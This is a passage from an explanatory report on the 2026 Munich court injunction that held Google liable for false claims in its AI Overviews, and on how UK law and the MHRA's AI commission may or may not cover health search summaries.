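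On 28 May 2026 a German court, the Regional Court of Munich, granted a temporary injunction (case 26 O 869/26) over AI Overviews that had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court held Google directly liable for the false statements (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). It reasoned that an AI Overview generates new content, whereas ordinary results list other people's pages (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Earlier German rulings that protected search engines therefore did not apply.

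The court also rejected the argument that Google could avoid responsibility by advising people to check the answer. Google repeated that argument after the ruling, saying that "people can dig deeper and verify". If other courts agree with the Munich court, a more prominent disclaimer might help readers without protecting the company.

The German decision is preliminary and does not bind British courts. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. The case concerned damage to reputation, and the publishers could point to a false statement about themselves, but an injured patient would probably have to prove that a summary caused the injury, which is very difficult without a record of the summary. The closest parallel among the charities' examples is the invented partnership between the Lullaby Trust and Purflo, which was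 also a false claim about named organisations.

Britain has no general AI law. The Online Safety Act requires search services to deal with illegal content and material harmful to children, which could cover some answers on suicide or eating disorders, but it doesn't require health information for adults to be accurate. Medical device law is stricter, but whether it applies depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do. Google offers AI Overviews as a general search feature, so that law probably doesn't cover them.

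That boundary may change. In September an independent commission published 44 recommendations in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The MHRA, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, regulates medical devices in the UK. The government accepted all the recommendations on 6 October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The commitments it reports concern AI-enabled medical devices, and none mentions search summaries. But the first recommendation is to consult on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them, and the MHRA plans to begin that consultation in 2027.
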